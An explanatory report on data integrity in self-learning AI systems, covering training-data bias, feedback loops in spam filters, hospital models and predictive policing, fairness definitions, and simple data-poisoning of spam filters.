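# Data integrity in self-learning AI systems: bias, feedback loops and data poisoning

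## What is a self-learning system, and when is its data sound?

A self-learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release as it learns from data gathered during use. Spam filters, fraud detectors and product recommenders often work this way, as do a growing number of software agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. *Recital 12*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, refers to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use".

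Much of the data that reaches a self-learning system comes from its own past decisions, from its users or from strangers. If the data are wrong, the next version learns the error. The data may be biased from the start, the system may distort them through its own outputs (a feedback loop), or someone may tamper with them on purpose (data poisoning).

### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its weights or parameters. In the most common kind of training, developers supply examples that pair an input, such as the text of an email, with a label, the answer attached to it: "spam", say, or "legitimate". A loss function turns the gap between the model's prediction and the label into a single number, which is large when the prediction is far off. Training adjusts the weights, usually in many small steps, to bring the average loss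 down. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, write the result as

$$\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; L(y, f_\theta(x))$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the label, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $D$ the training data. In words: choose the weights that give the smallest average loss over the data. The formula has no term for whether a label is true. If $D$ lists a legitimate message as spam, the way to a lower loss is to reproduce the mistake.

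### Training once, in batches or all the time

The simplest arrangement is to train a model once and leave it alone. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course page for developers, describes a model trained to predict flower purchases using only data from July and August. It works for some months, then fails badly around Valentine's Day. This is dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, lists other causes: a hospital changes its record software, a neighbourhood's population changes, or a celebrity's diagnosis sends many more people to the doctor with the same worry.

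The usual remedy is an update, a round of learning that replaces the deployed version with a new one. Many organisations update in batches, collecting data for a week or a year before they retrain, test and release. Under continuous updating, new data routinely flow into the model and the gap between versions shrinks, in the extreme, to nothing. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer version's diagnosis is not necessarily the right one.

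Large language models have mostly followed the batch pattern. Developers pretrain them on a very large body of text, fine-tune their behaviour with a smaller round of training, and then freeze the weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that praising a model during a chat does not change its weights. The praise can still have an effect later if the developer stores it and uses it to train the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts this with an imagined coding assistant whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. In January 2026 the Initiative's view was that the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale. Batch updates can still be frequent, as with the coding model in the editor Cursor.

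A system can also learn while its weights stay fixed. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve through experience, describes an agent's output $y$ as a draw from the distribution $P(y \mid C, \theta)$, where $\theta$ again stands for the weights and $C$ is the context (the prompt, stored memories, reusable skills and the program code around the model). Retraining changes $\theta$, while a new note in memory changes $C$. Either can alter what the agent does next time, so both count as self-learning here. Damage to the context is easier to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

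### How data returns to a deployed system

One way a system can affect its own training data is through the outcomes of its decisions. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model named CHARTwatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its wards will deteriorate. Each patient's outcome can serve as a label for retraining, but clinicians act on the alerts. When treatment prevents deterioration, a correct alert looks like a false alarm in the data. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, call this contamination bias.

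Users supply data more directly when they react to a system's output, for example by pressing a "Report Spam" button, leaving a star rating or accepting a suggested line of code. Developers can treat such a preference signal as a label, but it records only what the user did, and people click for many reasons.

Model output also returns to training data through the public web, where people post machine-generated text and images that developers later scrape. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) examined this cycle in image classification, visual role-labelling (identifying who does what in a picture) and language modelling. It found that retraining a deployed model can make it more useful while also amplifying its biases.

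Agents add two further routes. Some write notes for themselves. ExpeL extracts lessons from past attempts, and Voyager builds a library of small programs that it can run again. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as part of learning only when the agent later reuses it. Other agents produce their own exercises. Tool-R0, for example, trains a task generator together with a solver for those tasks. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists several related systems, including STaR, which generates solutions, filters them and trains on those that pass. When a system sets its own tasks, the quality of the data depends largely on the filter, because no person has written the examples.

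Whatever the route, the data pass through the same cycle. The operator deploys a version, and people see its outputs and act on them. Software logs some of what follows, but the log is never complete because it cannot include how people would have reacted to a message that nobody saw. Engineers then choose which records to keep and how to label them, either directly or through rules they have written. Training on these records produces new weights, while an agent with a memory writes a note instead. After any tests, the operator deploys the new version, and its outputs affect what is logged next. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) treats this cycle as one dynamical system, in which the distribution of the data in each round depends on the round before.

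### What data integrity means

In computer security, *data integrity* usually means that data have not been altered without authorisation. Most of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, take this form, though one also covers accidental change or loss. This meaning suits a bank transfer but is too narrow for training data. A log can be a perfect copy of what the system recorded and still cover the wrong people or contain labels that were false from the start. Official guidance on AI data security, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with American, British and New Zealand agencies, quotes a wider definition based on how trustworthy the data are. In this report, data have integrity when they are accurate, represent what they are meant to represent, and have not been altered without authorisation.

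Bias, feedback loops and poisoning can each make data unsound. Bias is a systematic error that comes from how people collected, measured or labelled the data. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Neither has to be intentional. In poisoning, someone deliberately inserts or alters data to change what the model learns. A single corrupted record may look the same in all three cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. Wider sampling corrects a bias but does little against an attacker who can send unlimited examples. Restricting access to the database will not stop a feedback loop that runs through authorised channels.

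### One spam filter, three failures

Take a company that filters its staff's email and retrains the filter every week. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, assumed much the same arrangement in their study of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns by counting words. Each word $w$ gets a raw score

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

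where $s_w$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ the share of the legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 points to spam. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, combines the most telling scores in a message, and by default labels the message as spam if the result is above 0.9.

Suppose the company trains on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" occurs in 30 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.75. But the legitimate messages all came from volunteers in the engineering department, who seldom receive invoices. Across the whole company, the word would have occurred in 90 of 1,000 legitimate messages, for a score of 0.25. The company has unintentionally made the filter too likely to mark the accounts department's mail as spam. Real collections of mail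 vary widely, and *"In vivo" spam filtering* discusses research datasets in which the proportion of spam ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%.

Labels can also be unrepresentative. In *The War Against Spam*, Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report that many Gmail users seldom or never press the spam button. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and engineers label unreported messages as legitimate, most of the new spam can enter the training data with the wrong label.

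The filter can then create a feedback loop. With "invoice" at 0.75, messages that combine it with other suspicious words land in the spam folder. Suppose 20 genuine invoices go there in a week. Hardly anyone opens the folder, so the invoices stay there. If the weekly update counts everything in the folder as spam, the score of "invoice" rises to about 0.83, although the mail itself has not changed. Leaving hidden mail out of the training set would stop the rise, but the filter would then get no evidence that it had hidden genuine mail. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) describes this second situation, in which labels arrive only for the items a system let through, and warns that it can cripple some classical learning methods. Gmail's sender reputation scores were similarly circular. According to Taylor and colleagues, they were based partly on the filter's own automatic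 classifications.

Finally, spammers open their own accounts and mark junk as legitimate. Suppose "lottery" occurs in 40 of the 1,000 spam messages and 2 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a score of 0.95. If 60 junk messages with that word enter the training set as legitimate, the score drops to about 0.41. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which groups of spammers reported masses of spam as "not spam". An attacker may also want a filter to block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues showed in experiments that control of 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes block so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from it.

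### Why an error can grow, or disappear sooner

A fixed model repeats its error at the same rate as long as the incoming cases stay the same. In a self-learning system, the error can enter the next training set. As a rough approximation, each update multiplies an error by a factor $r$, so an initial error $e_0$ becomes $e_0 r^t$ after $t$ updates. A fixed model has $r = 1$. After ten weekly updates, the error is about 2.6 times its original size if $r = 1.1$ and less than 3% of it if $r = 0.7$.

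Adam and colleagues studied the upward case with intensive-care records. In their example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies, so the wrong prediction looks correct in the records. When they simulated yearly updates under the worst-case assumption that every false alarm changes the recorded outcome, the models deteriorated over time. Accuracy measured against the recorded labels can still look stable or even improve, because the labels have moved towards the predictions. This makes this kind of error hard to detect using the system's own data.

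The damage need not grow steeply. Adam and colleagues found that frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones when all the old data stayed in the training set, but markedly more when older records dropped out. For CHARTwatch, where successful treatment causes the contamination, Colacci and colleagues estimated a loss of less than 2% at any one retraining, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. These losses add up over successive retrainings.

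Updating is also the quickest way to correct an error. The flower model will be wrong every February until someone rebuilds it, while a model with weekly updates could begin to adjust within days. Spam filters need this speed because, according to Taylor and colleagues, the content and source of a spam campaign can change by the hour. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 depends a good deal on where the new labels come from, especially whether any come from a source that the system has not influenced. If someone at the company had checked the spam folder and corrected the labels on those 20 invoices, the same weekly update would have lowered the score of "invoice" from 0.75 to about 0.50.

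## How does bias get into training data?

The spam filter trained on engineers' mail was biased before it sorted any messages, although nobody had planned this and every record was accurate. Much bias enters training data this way, through ordinary choices about whose data to record and what to treat as the right answer.

### Entry points

Sometimes the data accurately record an unequal past. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects of finding work. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, reports that it systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes. If employers have been slower to hire women, a model can forecast hiring correctly and still score women lower. Such a score is a poor measure of ability, and a service that uses it to ration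 help may turn away people who face the most obstacles. Written text can also record past inequality. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe how word2vec, a method that turns words into lists of numbers, learned the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" from Google News articles.

A group can also be missing from the sample, or too small to have much effect on the average loss that training reduces. Chouldechova and Roth give the example of an admissions test that most applicants prepare for with tutors and sit several times, while a minority do neither. Suppose that 90% of the students with a certain score had tutors, and 70% of that group finish college. Of the 10% without tutors, 85% finish. A model that minimises squared error and cannot tell the groups apart will predict 71.5% for all of them, which is 1.5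 points too high for the majority and 13.5 points too low for the minority.

Early commercial face-analysis systems performed much worse on Black women than on White men (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, 2023). Buolamwini and Gebru measured this gap in *Gender Shades* (2018). They also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of face images and about 86% of another.

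Developers often cannot observe what they want to predict, so they use a proxy label, a measurable stand-in. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. Suppose that 10% of the people in each of two districts commit an offence in a given year. Police catch 40% of the offenders in one district and 20% in the other, where they patrol less. The arrest rates are then 4% and 2%, although people offend at the same rate in both districts. According to Chouldechova and Roth, there is reason to believe that American arrest data, especially for drug crimes, overstate offending among minorities in this way.

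For other tasks, people called annotators write the labels by hand, and they may disagree. Suppose 30% of annotators would call a certain comment offensive, and a developer takes the majority verdict of three people chosen at random. The label will be "offensive" only about 22% of the time, so the vote underrepresents a minority view that may be held by the people the comment is about. Adding annotators will not help if they all share the same bias. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that features of African American English were correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the writers identified themselves as African American. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators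 were significantly less likely to call it offensive.

### A health algorithm that measured need by cost

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one of them for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They could see its inputs, scores and the quantity it predicted, and compare these with the medical records of a large academic hospital.

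The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

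At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias came from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower costs, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

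To measure the effect of this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated its removal. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The simulation, which did not involve retraining a model, raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. For a more practical test, they trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

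| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which accounted for somewhat less of the total cost. Doctors' discretion had a much smaller effect. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

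The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's structure and inputs but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. These figures come from past records, so they do not show how patients fared under the new label, which the manufacturer had not yet put into use.

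### Language models as recruiters

Bias in a language model is harder to trace to a particular label because it can come from the pretraining text or from fine-tuning. Researchers therefore test the finished model, often by giving it pairs of job applications that differ only in the candidate's name, a method from labour economics.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 24,024 such pairs to each of fourteen models and asked whether to advance the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured distinctively White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a large field experiment with human recruiters. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one that favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training may have pushed the models past neutrality, but their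 experiment could not isolate the cause.

The result also depends on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with models that looked unbiased in simple tests. They then added realistic details to the prompts, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts included instructions not to discriminate.

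*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. A candidate's place in the list had about as much effect as any demographic difference. However, the prompts were deliberately minimal, so the study does not rule out the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in more detailed settings.

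Bias in pay may follow a different pattern from bias in interviews. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries for résumés with identical work histories. On average, the models' estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The résumés also used stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which explained part of the gap.

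### Three definitions of fairness

These studies measure bias in different ways, and the choice of measure can determine whether they find it. Let $Y=1$ if a person will default on a loan and $\hat{Y}=1$ if the model flags the person as a likely defaulter. Let $S$ be the model's risk score and $G$ the person's group, $a$ or $b$.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

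$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

Equal error rates, also known as equalised odds, require the same false-positive rate (the share of good borrowers whom the model flags) and the same miss rate (the share of defaulters whom it fails to flag):

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=b)$$

$$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in both groups:

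$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=b) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Predictive parity is closely related to calibration but applies to the flag instead of the score. It requires precision, the share of flagged people who default, to be equal across groups. The last two definitions take $Y$ as the truth, so a faulty label can hide the bias. For example, the health algorithm was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness.

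The definitions conflicted in a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable White defendants to have received a high-risk rating. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct, and that equal precision makes some imbalance in error rates unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years.

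The reason is an identity that links the base rate $p$ (the share of a group with $Y=1$) to the false-positive rate (FPR), the miss rate (FNR) and precision (PPV):

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

A model can have the same precision (80%) and miss rate (30%) for two groups of 1,000 borrowers and still wrongly flag good borrowers at different rates. If the base rate of default in the first group is 40%, 400 people will default and the model catches 280 of them. At 80% precision, it flags 350 people in total, so 70 of the 600 good borrowers are false alarms, or about 11.7%. If the base rate in the second group is 20%, the model catches 140 of 200 defaulters and wrongly flags 35 of the 800 good borrowers, or about 4.4%. A good borrower in the first group is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged. Demographic parity also fails,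 because the model flags 35% of the first group and 17.5% of the second.

Better engineering cannot remove the conflict unless it produces perfect predictions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a more general result that, when base rates differ between groups, no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together, except in trivial cases.

### How much does the conflict matter?

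One reply is that approximate equality is enough. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed precision, miss rates and false-positive rates to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations then became possible when base rates were less than 20 points apart. The lending example, where the gap is exactly 20 points, can also meet this tolerance. If precision is 82.5% in the first group and 77.5% in the second, with miss rates of 32.5% and 27.5%, the false-positive rates are about 9.5% and 5.3%, so all three gaps are 5 points or less. But good borrowers in the first group still face 1.8 times the risk of a false alarm, so the tolerance reduces the disagreement without settling it. Bell and colleagues also found no selection that met all their conditions in one real-data task, predicting German exam results for rural and urban students in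 Ukraine.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) relaxed a different requirement and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It kept calibration strict and required only that a weighted sum of the two error rates match across groups. Where this was possible at all, the best method was to withhold the model's information for randomly chosen people, which makes their predictions worse in order to equalise an average across groups.

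Others separate the score from the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) calibrates the risk scores and then equalises the error rates of the decisions based on them. The theorem rules out meeting both conditions with a single output, but here each output has to meet only one. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead propose a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equal error rates.

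A more practical answer is to choose the measure that fits the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated. Matching the measure to the harm makes the conflict between measures manageable when the people affected agree on the main harm, which they did not in the COMPAS dispute.

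Accuracy also affects the size of the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, considered scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They added up miscalibration between groups and differences in average score among people with the same outcome, using suitable weights, and found that

$$\text{total unfairness} = \text{MSE} \times \big[P(G=a \mid Y=1) - P(G=a \mid Y=0)\big]$$

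where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. In the lending example, the first group supplies 400 of the 600 defaulters and 600 of the 1,400 good borrowers, so the bracket equals about 0.24. Cutting the mean squared error by a third would cut the total by a third. In their experiments, many fairness adjustments mainly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another. The total is a net figure, however, and opposite errors can cancel out in it without cancelling out for the people concerned.

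### How one round of training exaggerates a skew

A model can be more skewed than its data. Zhao and colleagues showed this for visual role-labelling in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). About 67% of the cooks in the training pictures were women, but the trained model labelled the cook as a woman about 84% of the time.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the cook's gender is clear in half the pictures and impossible to tell in the rest. The model labels the clear half correctly, so 67% of those labels are "woman". For each unclear picture, "woman" is the label most likely to be correct. If the model always chooses it, 83.5% of all labels are "woman", halfway between 67% and 100%. Choosing "woman" for only 67% of the unclear pictures would preserve the original proportion, but the model would be right on about 56% of them instead of 67%.

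Zhao and colleagues reduced the amplification by about 40% on this task, with almost no loss of accuracy, by constraining the model's predictions as a whole to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This method does not remove skew already in the data. If the predictions are later used as training data, the skew may grow over generations.

### What the corrections cost

Better labels address the source of the error, as the health study showed. They require people who know the field and often data that an organisation does not already have. In the health study, insurance claims already contained costs, but measuring illness well required medical records. The new label may also serve some of the operator's goals less well. For example, selecting patients by illness rather than cost is less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to control spending.

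Some corrections adjust the recorded label by an estimate of its bias. In the policing example, dividing each district's arrests by its detection rate would restore the equal rates of offending. In reality nobody knows the detection rates, and a wrong estimate introduces a new error. Chouldechova and Roth point out that any such correction depends on assumptions about how the measurement went wrong. The resulting drop in measured accuracy is visible at once, while the benefit depends on accepting that the recorded labels were a poor target.

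Reweighting is cheaper because it uses the data already collected. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 50 of 1,000 training examples, each of its examples can count four times, and each of the others about 0.84 times. This increases random error. The weighted sample is about as informative as 680 equally weighted examples, by a standard formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each example. Reweighting can also shift error from one group to another. In the admissions example, giving both groups equal weight changes the prediction to 77.5%, which is 7.5 points too high for one group and 7.5 too low for the other. To fit both, the model needs information that distinguishes them, such as how often each student sat the test.

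Weights also don't repair false labels, and neither does resampling, which repeats or drops examples instead of weighting them. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a comparison with data from hiring audits still showed a disparity of about 10%.

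Relabeling all of a language model's pretraining text is impractical, so some researchers correct the trained model instead. Karvonen and Marks located patterns of internal activity that correspond to race and gender and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model ran. This reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. The drop in scores on a general knowledge test ranged from less than 0.5% for some models to 3.7% for another.

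Collecting the missing data is the most direct remedy for an unrepresentative sample. In the admissions example, it could show how the test works for students without tutors. But collection takes time and money, and checking whom the sample leaves out may require sensitive information about race, health or disability. Some of the missing data also does not exist yet. For example, a lender has no repayment record for an applicant it turned down, and can get one only by approving loans against its own model's recommendation.

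## What happens when a system's decisions determine its future data?

Selective observation occurs when decisions determine which cases get a label. If a lender's model wrongly rates self-employed people as risky, the lender turns them down, and the next training set contains no repayments from them that could correct the rating. Similarly, police discover crime only where they patrol, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases that person.

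Retraining does not fill the gap in the data, because new data still come only from the cases the system selects. The errors that persist also tend to run in one direction. A lender can correct a model that is too generous to a group because it sees the defaults, but if the model is too strict, the lender does not find out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### One officer, two areas

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. PredPol, one of the first such products in the United States, divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side. In its published form, the model predicts the rate of incidents in box $n$ at time $t$ as

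$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} k\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu_n$ is the box's background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of earlier incidents there, $k$ is the size of their after-effect and $\omega$ the speed at which it fades. The sum runs over recorded incidents, so a crime that nobody recorded has no influence on it. When Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California, it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far away from their estimates of actual drug use.

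Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained this with a much simpler model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every recorded incident in B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The model is generous to the police in assuming that the officer discovers crime in each area at its true rate.

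If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should split the days evenly. Instead, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. A larger record makes the result less random but no more accurate. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If an urn started with those counts and crime was equal, the original imbalance would persist, and A's long-run share would very probably lie between 58% and 65%.

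Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. If A holds a share $x$ of the balls, and the officer discovers crime on a fraction $\lambda_A$ of visits to A and $\lambda_B$ of visits to B, then

$$P(\text{next new ball is A's}) = \frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B and the balls are evenly split, a new ball has a 47.6% chance of being A's. New balls therefore pull A's share below half, which makes the next one even less likely to be A's. The same thing happens at every share between 0% and 100%, so in the limit the police send the officer to B every day, although the right share for B would be 52.4%.

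Reaching that limit can take extremely long. With rates this close, the average path reaches 90% for B only after B's incident count has grown by a factor of about 31 billion. Discarding old records makes the drift much faster, because each new incident then carries more weight. PredPol trains on a limited window of past data, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball with a probability of 1% per day.

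They then ran the urn with estimates of daily drug use in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.82 in the second. In proportion to drug use, the first area should get $3.69/(3.69+2.82)$, or 56.7%, of the patrols. When the urn received only the incidents that officers discovered, the simulations converged on sending 100% of patrols there. On the average path, the first area's share after 1,000 days is about 94% if the urn forgets old incidents this way and about 70% if it doesn't. Dropping old records had a similar effect in the hospital simulations by Adam and colleagues.

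Police also learn of crime from residents' calls, which arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Let $w_d$ and $w_r$ be the weights on discovered and reported incidents, and suppose that both kinds occur in proportion to true crime. The share then settles where the new balls arrive in the same proportion as those already in the urn:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{w_r\lambda_A + w_d\lambda_A x}{w_r\lambda_B + w_d\lambda_B(1-x)}$$

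With equal weights and the Oakland rates, $x$ is 59.9%, about three points too high. For the busiest area and a randomly chosen one with 2.36 incidents a day, $x$ is about 66% instead of 61%. Residents' reports turn a runaway feedback loop into a fixed and fairly modest error if people report crime equally readily in both areas.

### Undoing the effect of the patrols

The equations also suggest a correction. On an average day, officers discover $x\lambda_A$ incidents in A and $(1-x)\lambda_B$ in B, so the records reflect the patrol shares as well as the crime rates. Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each discovered incident with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols. The expected additions become

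$$x(1-x)\lambda_A \quad \text{and} \quad x(1-x)\lambda_B$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both, so the balls now arrive in the ratio of the crime rates.

Suppose two areas, A and B, both have a crime rate of 10%, and police make 900 visits to A and 100 to B. They discover about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. If they keep 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, nine remain from each area, but 82 of the 100 records are lost. A less wasteful method keeps every record and divides each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 for both. Survey statisticians use the same method, known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

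Ensign and colleagues filtered only the discovered incidents, since residents' calls did not depend on patrols in their model. In their simulations, the corrected urn converged on the right shares. They also filtered the data going into PredPol, without changing the software, and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. PredPol's predictions, which had fluctuated wildly from run to run, were still noisy but now varied around the correct ratio.

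The correction removes only the effect of how often officers visit an area. If officers catch a larger share of offenders in one district than in another for the same number of visits, the corrected record will still exaggerate the difference in crime between them or show one that doesn't exist. An area that officers never visit has no records to reweight. If they visit an area 1% of the time, each record from it counts a hundred times, so a few chance discoveries can dominate the estimate.

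Residents of different districts may also report crime at different rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used each district's reporting rate. The software predicted fewer hot spots where victims reported crime less often, whatever the actual level of crime. More generally, Chouldechova and Roth point out that the urn correction works only as well as the urn model describes the relationship between crime, policing and arrests, which is often unknown and very hard to infer from data.

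### Evidence from real patrols

Los Angeles police tested a PredPol-type algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days with the algorithm's maps to arrests on days with the analyst's. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm.

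The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and other days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime. Arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two.

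Randomisation makes this good evidence on the narrow question of whether replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's changes who gets arrested that day. It provides little evidence about runaway feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so any lasting distortion of the crime records would have affected both. The algorithm also learned from burglaries and car crime, which victims mostly report themselves, whereas Lum and Isaac's simulation used drug crime. And if the analysts' maps already led to biased arrests, equal results would mean that the algorithm's maps led to equally biased ones. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased, and that they had no data on stops and searches.

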